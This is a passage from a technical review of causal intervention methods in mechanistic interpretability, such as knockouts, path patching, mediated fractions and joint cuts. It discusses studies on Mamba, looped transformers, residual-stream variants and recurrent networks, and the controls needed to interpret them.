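Aₜ determines how much of the old state is kept, Bₜ determines what the input adds to the state, and Cₜ determines what the output reads from it. D lets the input reach the output without passing through the state. The model calculates Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the current input, a property called selectivity. The input therefore supplies content for the state and also controls what the block keeps, writes and reads.

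Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Bilinear Input Modulation for Mamba*, built a variant that modifies the input before it enters the block, using a product of the input and the previous state. They sent the modified input to the selectivity calculation only, to the state input only, or to both, and used the original input wherever they withheld the modified one. They tested the variant on predicting a pendulum driven by its last 24 inputs and on NARMA-10, which requires multiplying present values by remembered ones. The table gives mean prediction errors over three random seeds.

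| Route that receives the modified input | Pendulum | NARMA-10 (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.667 | 1.54 |
| Selectivity only | 0.259 | 1.54 |
| State input only | 26.47 | 1.96 |
| Neither | 60.12 | 3.70 |

On NARMA-10, the selectivity route alone gave the full improvement, and the state-input route alone gave 81% of it. This suggests that either route can largely replace the other, although Fujii and Yamakita call them complementary. The pendulum results are harder to interpret because the errors vary widely between seeds. In a larger comparison with 11 seeds, the unmodified network had a mean error of 27 and a standard deviation of 52, so the gap between 26.47 and 60.12 may be due to chance.

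Fujii and Yamakita do not state outright that they retrained each variant, but they report results over several seeds, which implies that they trained the networks separately. If so, the table shows what a network can learn with one route, as with Koutsiaris's hybrid models, but not how much a network trained with both routes depends on each. Measuring that would require switching one route's input to xₜ while running the trained two-route network.

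The selectivity route also combines state and readout effects, since it changes the state through Aₜ and Bₜ but only the current readout through Cₜ. Separating these effects would take another cut, between Cₜ and the pair Aₜ and Bₜ.

Fujii and Yamakita attribute the weak NARMA-10 result of a faster variant (an error of 3.43) to its lack of a selectivity route. Another comparison casts doubt on this part of their explanation, since the variant with only the state-input route lacks a selectivity route too, and its error was 1.96. The faster variant also replaces the previous state in the product with learned constants, which may be the more important difference.

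### Attention knockout without attention

Since Mamba's state update is linear in the state, the output at position i splits into one term for each token up to that position:

yᵢ = Σⱼ CᵢAᵢAᵢ₋₁…Aⱼ₊₁Bⱼxⱼ + Dxᵢ

The factor in front of xⱼ acts as an attention weight. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) sets this factor to zero for a chosen pair of positions. In the two-step example, x₁ contributes 3 of the 7 units in y₂. Knocking out that link lowers y₂ to 4 but leaves h₂ unchanged, so step 3 still receives what x₁ contributed to the state. Removing x₁ from the state update would also lower y₂ to 4, but it would change y₁ and every later step too. Knocking out one factor does not enlarge the others, whereas masking an attention score enlarges the remaining weights, because attention weights must add up to one and these factors need not.

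A Mamba block mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the state, using a short convolution that combines each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out that information about a token therefore also enters the state at the next three positions. When the study cut the link from one token to a later one in Mamba-2.8B, the later position could often still use information from the earlier token in copying and factual recall. The study therefore blocked a token's influence on all later positions instead, which prevents this leak but no longer isolates the effect on a single later position.

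Endy and colleagues argue that the single-link knockout is still informative, because it reproduced the main pattern known from transformers. They used 672 factual prompts that all their models answered correctly, and blocked links to the last token over windows of nine layers. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, blocking links from the subject in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer. The leak cannot explain this drop, since it would only make the cut less effective. It does weaken null results, because the information may have reached the last token through a neighbouring token.

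GPT-2 depended on the words for the relation in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. Comparisons between model sizes need more care because nine layers are 37.5% of the smallest models' depth, and the knockout damaged those models most.

Endy and colleagues found that blocking the last token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1, however low it had been. They leave the cause open. The cut removes what the current input contributes through the state but still lets Dxᵢ pass. The models already answered every test prompt correctly, so an edit that simply made every prediction more extreme would have the same effect. Running the test on prompts the models answer incorrectly would show whether the cut helps the model recall facts or only makes it more confident.

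Mamba also allows knockouts by memory length, because each hidden dimension decays at its own rate. Endy and colleagues blocked the path from the subject to the last token in only the slowest-decaying third of the dimensions, and this had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them. Blocking the fastest third had little or no effect. Much of this follows from the decay rates, because a dimension that halves at every token keeps only 3% of its content after five tokens. The experiment also shows that the model uses the slow dimensions to carry the subject.

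### Where state space models retrieve an association

Networks with the same accuracy can carry information to the output by different routes. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures on associative recall. In this task, the input is a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the correct output is the value paired with that key. For the input "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the correct output is 3.

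The researchers corrupted the relevant key in the list, then restored the clean activation at one position in the input to the second layer and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. Recovery at the value ("3") means that the first layer had already attached the key to the value there, which is the induction mechanism. Recovery at the final query means that the first layer had retrieved the answer directly. Recovery at the key means that the second layer still had to retrieve the answer.

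With 32 pairs in the list, attention models reached 100% accuracy, and nearly all showed full recovery at the value. A model called Based, which combines linear attention with short convolutions, also used induction and reached 99%. The best Mamba model reached 91%, but its recovery was almost entirely at the query. Its first layer had to carry the pairs forward until the query arrived.

Direct retrieval was not always inferior. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, associative treecall, in which a grammar links related symbols in a tree, so they need not be adjacent. The architectures mostly kept their mechanisms, but in one setting with few symbols and long grammar rules, Mamba reached 92% and attention reached 81%.

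The interventions replaced activations between layers, not inside the part of the Mamba block that updates the state, so they show where the association was available but not whether the recurrent state or the short convolution built it. To study the convolution, Arora and colleagues trained new Mamba models in which it was narrower. Accuracy jumped when the width increased from one token to two, and models without the convolution failed to learn the task. Arora and colleagues conclude that the convolution is responsible for the association. Because these models were trained with the altered convolution, the results show that Mamba needs access to the previous token to learn recall. How much the convolution and the state each contribute in a trained model with the usual width of four remains open.

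### Ablation within a time window

Restoring a position works well when the important positions are known in advance. In other recurrent networks, a unit may matter only briefly, at a moment the experimenter has to find. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, presented at ICML 2026, ablates units during limited time windows and combines these ablations with the Jacobian of the state update. This matrix of derivatives, ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ, describes how a small change in each unit affects every unit at the next step. Multiplying the matrices for successive steps predicts the effect over several steps. In the two-step example, the Jacobian is 0.5 at every step, so a small change shrinks to an eighth of its size after three steps.

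A windowed ablation measures the actual effect of a large change but combines all the routes by which the unit acted in that window. The Jacobians describe connections between particular units, but only for small changes around the path the network took. The study reports that combining the two methods recovered the circuits with high precision in synthetic tasks with known mechanisms.

It also applied the method to anatomically constrained networks trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. Units representing VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, contributed to the response to unexpected stimuli at specific times, a contribution that analyses averaging over time had missed. This result applies to the trained networks, and experiments on brains are needed to test whether the neurons act the same way.

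### Looped transformers can rebuild what an ablation removes

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times while computing a single token, passing its state from one loop to the next, so its recurrence runs over depth rather than time. Wang and Reid examined two such language models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (September 2026). Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and its developers trained it to predict the next token at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers, 16 times in this study, and feeds an encoding of the prompt back into the core at each repetition.

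Wang and Reid removed a concept that the answer depends on. For each concept, they used average derivatives to find the direction in the state that promotes the corresponding word at a later layer, then subtracted the state's component along that direction at every token position. In a broader test, they removed the ten word directions that together best reconstructed each state. The table shows how many initially correct answers remained correct. "Early" means loop 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last of three groups of repetitions in Huginn.

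| Directions removed | Where | Ouro (of 42) | Huginn (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, for the concept | Early only | 42 | 28 |
| One, for the concept | Last only | 32 | 17 |
| One, for the concept | All | 30 | 17 |
| Ten best | Early only | 6 | 27 |
| Ten best | Last only | 0 | 0 |
| Ten best | All | 0 | 1 |
| Ten random | All | 37 | 26 |

Removing the concept from Ouro's last loop changed ten answers, but removing it from the second loop had no effect. Wang and Reid attribute this to later loops deriving the concept again. Only six answers survived the ten-direction test, which shows that loop 2 was not idle. Ouro could apparently compensate for a narrow deletion but not a broad one.

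The ablation results could also mean that loop 2 represents the concept along several directions, so that removing one of them never deleted it. Stronger evidence for rebuilding comes from an experiment in which Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of 192 trials when they maintained the swap in loops 2 to 4, but in only 21% when they made it in loop 2 alone. In the trials where the swap in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 among all possible tokens at the end of that loop. By loop 4, its median rank had fallen to 44, and the original answer ranked first again.

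Swaps in loop 4 alone succeeded in 25% of trials. Rebuilding cannot explain the failures, because loop 4 is the last loop. The original answer already ranked first when loop 4 began, and the swap raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. A cut or swap in a single loop can therefore fail because it comes too early or too late.

In Huginn, the early cut had almost no effect, even with ten directions. Wang and Reid traced this to the prompt encoding, which enters at each repetition. They changed only this input and not the state, which corresponds to cutting x from f in the two-step example. When they removed the encoding from repetition 8 onwards, the answer's median rank worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and soon reached chance. When they replaced it with the encoding of a prompt that differed in one word, the final answer changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30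 tests, even when only the last few repetitions received the new encoding.

Replacing the encoding is a more convincing test than removing it, because Huginn never ran without the encoding in training and removing it might break the computation. The replacement is an ordinary input, and with it the old answer faded within about two repetitions. The concept was therefore present throughout all 16 repetitions more because the network kept recomputing it than because it was stored. This does not show that feeding the prompt back in is the better design, because Ouro and Huginn also differ in size and training. However, Wang and Reid found nearly the same results in a version of Ouro trained further on reasoning, where removing one direction from loop 2 left 97% of answers intact and removing ten left 11%.

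### Parallel streams

In an ordinary transformer, all components read from a shared sum of earlier outputs, so a path-restricted cut requires a second copy of that sum. Some newer architectures keep parts of the sum separate or give each connection an explicit weight, which lets an experimenter switch off a route by setting one stored quantity to zero.

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream in two. Attention writes to a "token stream", which starts as the token embeddings, and the MLP layers write to a "context stream", which starts at zero. Queries, keys and MLP layers read the sum of both streams, while values come only from the token stream. An MLP layer can therefore influence where later heads attend, but those heads cannot copy what it writes.

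They trained a small model of this kind with both streams and removed one at a time while it ran.

| Change | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | – |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 | 36% |
| Token stream replaced with random token embeddings | 3.65 | 28% |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |

Kerce and Fox write that random embeddings did more damage than zeros, but their figures show the opposite. They take the larger effect of removing the token stream as confirmation that the streams have separate functions. The comparison is uneven because removing the token stream deletes the input embeddings as well as everything attention has added.

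The effect also depends on where the token stream is zeroed. If it were zeroed from the first layer, the model would receive no information about the text, and the loss would probably rise well above 3.89. The researchers may have zeroed it only in later layers or at the output, but their account does not specify the layer. Zeroing it only at the output would be a readout-only cut for all attention layers together, while zeroing it earlier would also change what later layers read.

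A separate comparison used retrained models whose token stream stayed fixed at the embeddings, with all learned changes going to the context stream. They reached a loss of 2.66, compared with 2.67 for models that updated both streams. Attention can therefore learn to work without writing to the token stream, but this comparison does not measure how much a model trained to write to that stream depends on doing so.

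Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, studied hyper-connections, an architecture in which several residual streams run side by side. At each layer, one set of weights combines the streams into the layer's input, another distributes its output among them, and a matrix mixes the streams with one another. In their model of 781 million parameters, which has four streams, they set two streams to zero at one layer and measured the change in the predictions as a KL divergence. Then they restored one of the two:

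recovery = 1 − KL(one stream missing) / KL(both missing)

The mixing weights depend on the input, so the researchers froze them at their clean values. Otherwise, removing a stream would also have changed how the model routes the others.

Restoring stream 0 while stream 2 stayed missing recovered 81% of the divergence, and restoring stream 2 while stream 0 stayed missing recovered 75%. Peng and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, since each stream can make up for much of the other's loss. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 recovered 82%, but restoring stream 1 recovered only 67%.

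However, recoveries can be high without redundancy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the logits. If two streams shift the logits equally and in the same direction, losing both causes four times the divergence of losing one, so restoring either gives a recovery of 75% even though neither replaces the other. The unequal pair, streams 1 and 3, also fits this picture, since the square roots of the remaining divergences give shares of 0.42 and 0.58, which add up to 1. This calculation is only rough, because the figures are averages over layers and some of the changes were large. Measuring the effect of the same cuts on the logits would better test whether the streams overlap.

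### Routing weights and their causal effect

Another architecture, block attention residuals, replaces the plain sum in the residual stream with a weighted average. Each attention or MLP layer receives

input = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

where the hᵢ are the embedding, summaries of earlier blocks of layers, and the block in progress. The weights αᵢ add up to one, and the model calculates them from its activations. To cut the link from one source to one layer, an experimenter sets the corresponding α to zero and rescales the others. Attention and MLP layers have separate weights, so the cut can hide a source from one type of layer and leave it visible to the other.

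Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, made these cuts in a 0.6-billion-parameter model with routing weights learned in training. The model answered 200 multiple-choice questions that required retrieving a value from a list of key-value pairs. The table compares each source's average weight with the fall in the right answer's log-probability when that source was missing.

| Source | Weight, attention | Fall, attention | Weight, MLP | Fall, MLP |
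|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The MLP layers gave the current block more than twice the weight of the embedding, yet removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current block. Rescaling is unlikely to explain the difference, because at these average weights, removing the current block multiplies the remaining weights by about 2.5, compared with 1.3 for the embedding. Javadov concludes that routing weights are useful for choosing which routes to test but do not measure their causal importance.

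Nearly all the damage from removing the embedding came from MLP layers in the first third of the model, while older blocks mattered mainly to attention in the last third. Early layers have as few as two sources, so the embedding may have a much larger weight there than its average of 0.228. Weights for individual layers might therefore predict the effects of removal better than these averages do.

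Javadov also tested an ordinary model of the same size, loaded into the same architecture with a fixed routing schedule whose weights did not depend on the text. Removing the current block lowered accuracy from 56% to 31%, and no other removal had a substantial effect. An explicit switch is therefore useful for an experiment even when its setting does not show what the model has learned. Javadov notes that when removing a source has no effect, the remaining sources may still be supplying the same information.

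## Testing a claim about a route: frozen mediators, joint cuts and controls

Javadov's caution about null results applies to any single cut, because another route may have compensated for the one that was cut. A large effect is also ambiguous, because the cut may have disrupted the network more broadly. To show that a component acts through a particular route, an experimenter has to combine several runs.

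### The runs and what they support

Suppose the claim is that component C affects the answer through route A, and that B is another candidate route.

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clean run, and full ablation of C | The total effect |
| A cut, everything else clean | What the network loses without A |
| B cut, everything else clean | What the network loses without B |
| A and B cut together | What they carry jointly; any further loss under full ablation comes by other routes |
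| C ablated, only A restored to its clean value | What A can do alone |
| A control route cut, similar to A in type and layer | How much damage comes from making any such cut |
| The same cuts with a second replacement value | Whether the result depends on the value inserted |
| The same cuts on new inputs | Whether the result holds beyond the data used to find A |

If A and B are the only routes, restoring A in the ablated network is the same run as cutting B in the clean one, and the list reduces to the four runs used earlier to separate direct and indirect effects. Most components in a transformer have many more routes, which stay intact when B is cut in the clean network but remain cut when only A is restored in the ablated one.

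The next table shows what different combinations of results support.

| A cut alone | Only A restored | Control route cut | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the effect lost | Most recovered | Little lost | A carries the effect on these inputs |
| Most lost | Little recovered | Little lost | The output needs A together with another route, as in the "both needed" network |
| Little lost | Most recovered | Little lost | A is enough, but another route can replace it, as in "either sufficient" |
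| Little lost | Little recovered | Little lost | The effect takes other routes, or A works only in combination; cut several routes together |
| Part lost | Part recovered | Little lost | A carries part of the effect; joint cuts can locate the rest |
| A change opposite to the total effect | A change opposite to the total effect | Little lost | A works against the component's overall effect |
| Most lost | Any result | As much lost as with A | None about A, because any similar cut does the same damage |

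These conclusions hold only for the replacement value and inputs tested. Zero and mean replacement can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, as they did for the neurons Yavuz studied.

### The mediated fraction

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) asked whether a few later heads pass on the effect of one early head. They studied AION-1, a transformer trained on more than 200 million astronomical observations. They left its 12-block encoder unchanged and trained a small readout to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by cosmic expansion, which indicates its distance. The predictions had an R² of 0.869 with brightness measurements alone and 0.931 with images added.

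Zeroing head 3 in the first block lowered R² by 0.052, most of what the images had added. Dust absorbs and reddens a galaxy's light, and in the dustiest fifth of the galaxies the drop was 0.108. To find later heads that might carry this effect, Zhang and colleagues estimated the importance of all 144 heads from gradients and zeroed the five most promising outside the first block. Four had effects above their threshold for the dustiest galaxies and became the candidate mediators.

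The researchers first used path patching to remove head 3's output from the queries, keys and values of one candidate at a time. Cutting the strongest link reproduced only 7.1% of the effect of ablating head 3. Cutting links to control heads, chosen for their low estimated importance, reproduced at most 0.16%. However, cutting a link changed the receiving head's output by 79% to 105% of its normal size for candidates and by 49% to 79% for controls. The candidates therefore depend heavily on head 3, but little of that dependence affects the prediction. The study of the jet classifier measured only the change in the receivers, and that measure would have made these links look important.

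To test the four heads jointly, Zhang and colleagues ablated head 3 while freezing all four at their clean outputs, and calculated the mediated fraction:

M = 1 − (effect with the mediators frozen) / (effect without freezing)

M is 1 if freezing the mediators removes the whole effect of the ablation, and 0 if it removes none. The table gives the results for the dustiest galaxies. The drops in the second and third rows follow from M.

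| Heads frozen during the ablation | M | Interval | Drop in R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.108 |
| The four candidates | 0.030 | −0.006 to 0.064 | about 0.105 |
| Four control heads | −0.041 | −0.051 to −0.032 | about 0.112 |

Freezing a head changes the computation even if the head mediates nothing, so the control row is necessary. Freezing the control heads made the ablation slightly more harmful, a change about as large as the one from freezing the candidates. A head can therefore affect the prediction and respond strongly to head 3 without carrying much of head 3's effect.

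The two tests differ in their starting run as well as in the number of heads. Path patching cuts one direct link in the clean run, while freezing restores the mediators in the ablated run. Freezing therefore blocks every path through the mediators, including paths that first pass through other heads. If routes interact, the tests can give different results. In the "both needed" network, cutting the mediated route removes the whole effect, but freezing the mediator during the ablation recovers nothing, so M is 0. A low M is therefore not enough to dismiss a mediator.

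In the astronomy model, the small effects of the single links make that explanation less likely. Cutting all four links together in an otherwise clean run would test it further, since the four heads could compensate for one another. The effect might still pass through MLP layers, through many weak links, or directly along the residual stream, none of which these tests cover.

### Blocking the whole residual stream

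A mediated fraction close to 1 can also be weak evidence about the route. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning methods that teach a model to respond the same way with or without misleading additions to the prompt. In this experiment, the addition suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They trained four versions of Gemma-3-4B, each with a different method. Three methods matched internal activations between the two prompts, and the fourth, BCT, trained the model to answer the misleading prompt as it answered the plain one.

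For each method, Gautam and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations of the trained model and those of the original. They then ran the original model three times on each of 32 prompts:

1. Run the model without changes.
2. Add the average difference to an attention or MLP output, and record how far the residual stream moves at each later layer.
3. Add it again, but subtract the recorded movement from the stream at one later layer.

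The outcome was the change in the margin between the correct answer and the suggested one. The mediated fraction was

(mean change in run 2 − mean change in run 3) / (mean change in run 2)

It was close to 1 for all four methods at each intermediate layer tested. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the residual stream carries the effect.

In a transformer, however, this result follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. If x is the normal stream and Δ the recorded movement, then run 3 continues from

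x + Δ − Δ = x

All later layers at that position then receive what they would have received without the addition. The fraction could fall well below 1 only if the effect travelled by a path that the subtraction did not cover, such as another token position. A high value rules out a large effect through such paths, but it does not show which components wrote Δ or which used it.

Blocking the stream can give the same result for methods whose directions differ greatly. In the same study, it did so for all four methods, even though BCT's direction had almost no similarity to the others in layer 13 and pointed partly the opposite way at the MLP output of layer 28, with cosines of −0.22 to −0.45. A narrower test of links from attention outputs to later MLP outputs did distinguish the methods. For several of these links, BCT's mediated fraction had the opposite sign to that of the other methods'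 average direction.

Gautam and colleagues also copied one residual activation at layer 26 from a trained model into the original model. This recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on prompts that only the trained models had answered correctly. The result shows that the information is available at that point, but the residual stream there contains the outputs of all earlier layers.

A high fraction is more informative when it concerns a single component. In one experiment in *Through the Looking Glass*, 86% of the effect of a drive applied two layers upstream passed through one trained MLP unit, in a model with 3,072 such units per layer. Subtracting Δ from the input of only one component, such as a single MLP layer or the output layer, while leaving it in the stream for all the others could make the blocking test similarly specific.

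### Cutting several links together

Ablations that have small effects separately can have a large effect together. Zhang and colleagues ablated head 3 only at the central image tokens, then only at the outer ones. The resulting drops were 3% and 42% as large as the drop from ablating it at all image tokens. The two sets cover the whole image, so more than half of the effect appears only when the head is ablated at both.

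In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found a similar pattern among attention links. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to apply a sequence of moves to a small state and write down the state after each move. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers supplied the correct states up to a chosen point. They flipped the internal value of this bit at the token for its latest value, leaving the printed text unchanged. If the model uses the internal value, it should apply the next move to the flipped bit.

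It did so in 80% of tests under the rules of the quaternion group and in 91% under those of the dihedral group. Random edits of the same rank succeeded about 2% of the time. In a separate test, the model wrote the earlier states itself, and where it had written them correctly, flipping the bit worked in 66% and 90% of cases. For later cuts, Shih and colleagues measured selectivity, which is the share of answers that followed the edited bit minus the share that followed the original.

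Shih and colleagues then cut attention links to the position where the model computes the next state. Under the quaternion rules, cutting one link in layer 22 reduced selectivity from 0.595 to 0.035. The same link was the strongest under the dihedral rules, but most of the effect remained without it, so they tested a group of four links.

| Link cut (dihedral rules) | Selectivity lost when cut alone | Extra loss when added to the other three |
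|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, from the edited bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, from the move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, from the edited bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, from the edited bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| All four | 0.532 | – |

The separate losses add up to 0.472, close to the joint loss of 0.532, but the links interact strongly in both directions. Cutting the layer 23 link has the smallest effect on its own, but it adds 0.258 to the loss when the other three are already cut, probably because this link partly compensates for them. Most of the layer 19 link's effect, by contrast, disappears when the others are already cut. A search that ranked links by their separate effects and kept the top three would have left out the layer 23 link, which makes the second-largest contribution to the group.

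### Fixed selections and matched controls

With many candidate links, cutting some group of them will do a lot of damage by chance on the data used to choose it. Shih and colleagues scanned 38 candidates, used two data samples to help choose four links, and then kept that group fixed. They had also decided in advance to report ten samples. Cutting the group removed an average of 68.7% of the selectivity across all ten samples and 68.4% across the eight that played no part in the selection, so choosing the links on the first two did not noticeably inflate the estimate. The researchers had set 70% as the minimum for a strong result, so they call this one partial.

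In control tests, cutting matched links from the part of the state that does not depend on order, or links to a different destination, left selectivity within 0.035 of its baseline in every sample. With the four links cut and the bit unedited, the model still gave the right next state about 88% of the time, so the cut had not broken the task in general.

The researchers also compared the chosen group with 1,000 random groups of four attention links. The random groups had a median loss of 0.055, and 95% of their losses were below 0.254. When the random groups were matched more closely, with three links from the edited bit and one from the move, these figures rose to 0.093 and 0.336. The chosen group still caused a larger loss than 99% of them. At least one random group had an even larger loss, 1.022, so the chosen links are an unusually strong route but not the strongest possible one.

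Restoring the four links' contributions returned selectivity to baseline in all ten samples. This appears only to undo the cut, so it mainly confirms that the procedure changed nothing else. Cutting every link from the edited token and the move, then restoring only these four, would better test whether those four are enough.

A control can also expose a faulty cut. Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove only the information about dust from head 3's output. They first fitted the removal to the head's average output over all tokens. This distorted the individual tokens so badly that it did more damage than zeroing the whole head, even when they fitted it to shuffled dust labels. They then fitted the removal token by token, which lowered R² no more than its shuffled control did. This suggests that the prediction does not rely on the dust information that a linear probe can find in that output.

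Such a null result needs evidence that the method could have detected an effect. Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure to remove the information that predicts how much the images change each redshift estimate, and R² fell by 0.019 more than it did with the control. *Through the Looking Glass* reports a null result that came from the measurement itself. Scores for what components write and what later ones read had a correlation of −0.02 when the two sides used different coordinates, and 0.28 when both used the later component's coordinates.

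### Combinations that no input produces

The main objection to partial cuts is that they put the network into a state that never occurs in an ordinary run. Ordinarily, every later component that reads a given output receives the same value, but a partial cut gives one the ablated value and another the clean value. Taking the replacement from a real prompt does not solve this, because the combination may be abnormal even if each value is normal.

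A toy network shows the danger. As before, r is what the readout receives and s is what later computation receives. Let the output be

Y = 2r + 5(r − s)²

In every ordinary run r equals s, so the squared term is zero and the network behaves exactly like 2r.

| Run | r | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Readout-only cut | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| State-only cut | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Full ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

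The total effect is 2, but the direct effect is −3 and the indirect effect is −5. Both partial cuts mostly measure a mechanism that no input activates.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant et al., ICLR 2026) shows that common interventions often move activations away from those a model produces naturally. It distinguishes harmless divergences, which do not affect later computation, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways and change behaviour. The squared term in the toy network is one such hidden pathway. An unusual activation is therefore a reason for further checks, but does not by itself invalidate the result.

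How much the objection matters depends on where the routes meet again. After a readout-only or state-only cut in a transformer, they meet only in the output layer, which is linear once the scale is fixed, so nothing like the squared term can arise there. The mixed run as a whole can still be strange. For example, when McDougall and colleagues cut L10H7 only from later components, another head suppressed the same token a second time. A hidden pathway is more likely when the cut is between components in the middle of a network, or inside a recurrent block whose readout combines its input and state nonlinearly.

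Defenders of partial cuts can reply that direct effects are defined by this mixture. Pearl's patient takes the drug together with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it, which also never happens. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't justify using direct effects to predict the model's behaviour on real prompts. The toy network's direct effect of −3 would be a poor guide to its behaviour on those prompts.

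Running all four combinations helps detect the problem. In the toy network, the interaction T − D − S is 10, five times the total effect, which is a clear warning. A small interaction is reassuring, although deviations in the two mixed runs could cancel out.

Experimenters can also compare the size of an edit with changes that occur naturally. Shih and colleagues did this for activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The two tasks were turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The researchers gave the model ten examples with shuffled answers, and the vector was supposed to restore the right behaviour. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the effect of copying in activations from a correctly ordered prompt at all remaining layers.

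| | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector, relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Effect at the length of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of copying the natural activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The steering vectors changed the answers only when they were far larger than the natural difference between the two prompts. Shih and colleagues conclude that successful steering need not recreate the activation the model itself would use. They also tried other vectors of the same length. In Llama, only the vector made for the task worked. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task had an effect of 67%, more than the vector made for the task, which suggests that much of the effect in Qwen was not specific to the task.

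Predicting the specific answer that an intervention should produce is a stronger reply to the objection. Shih and colleagues' edit to the order-dependent bit is itself inconsistent, because the printed token shows one value and the internal state holds the other. General disruption could lower accuracy but would be unlikely to make the model apply each possible next move correctly to the edited value. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the move, the answer changed as the rules required. They also copied in an activation from a real occurrence of the flipped state, which had originally led to a different answer. Under the quaternion rules, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the copied state's original continuation in 20%. The real activation worked as well as their constructed average, so the result does not depend on an artificial replacement value.

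### Retraining the readout after a cut

A cut can also lower performance because the readout no longer matches the state. Suppose ablating a pathway shifts a recurrent state but leaves the needed information in it. A readout trained on the old state would fail, and the experimenter might conclude that the pathway had supplied the information. The experimenter can test for this mismatch by retraining only the readout with the pathway still off.

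Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, used this control in a recurrent network with an added module inspired by the cerebellum. At each step, the module reads the current input and the recurrent state, and its output bₜ enters the next state update:

hₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)hₜ + α · φ(W_h hₜ + W_x xₜ + b + bₜ)

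Here α sets how quickly the state changes, φ is a nonlinear function and b is a constant. The answer is a linear function of the state alone, so the module has no readout path and can affect the answer only through the state.

The network learned two tasks on sequences of zeros and ones. In delayed matching, it outputs whether the last bit equals the bit N − 1 steps earlier. In parity, it outputs whether the last N bits contain an odd number of ones. After training, Voce and colleagues set bₜ to zero and measured accuracy, then retrained the readout and measured accuracy again.

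| Task | Fall in accuracy with the module off | After retraining only the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed matching | 37 percentage points | Partial recovery at larger N, still well below the intact network |
| Parity | 45 percentage points, to near chance | Little recovery |

The paper's main text states that accuracy did not recover, but its appendix reports a partial recovery on delayed matching. A mismatched readout can explain some of the loss on that task at larger N, but it explains little of the loss on parity, where the state itself must have lost most of the information that a linear readout can use.

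A mismatch can remain after the readout is retrained, because the recurrent weights also developed with the module's signal present. Setting that signal to zero may push the state into a range where those weights work badly. Replacing bₜ with its mean would test whether the network needs only a constant signal.
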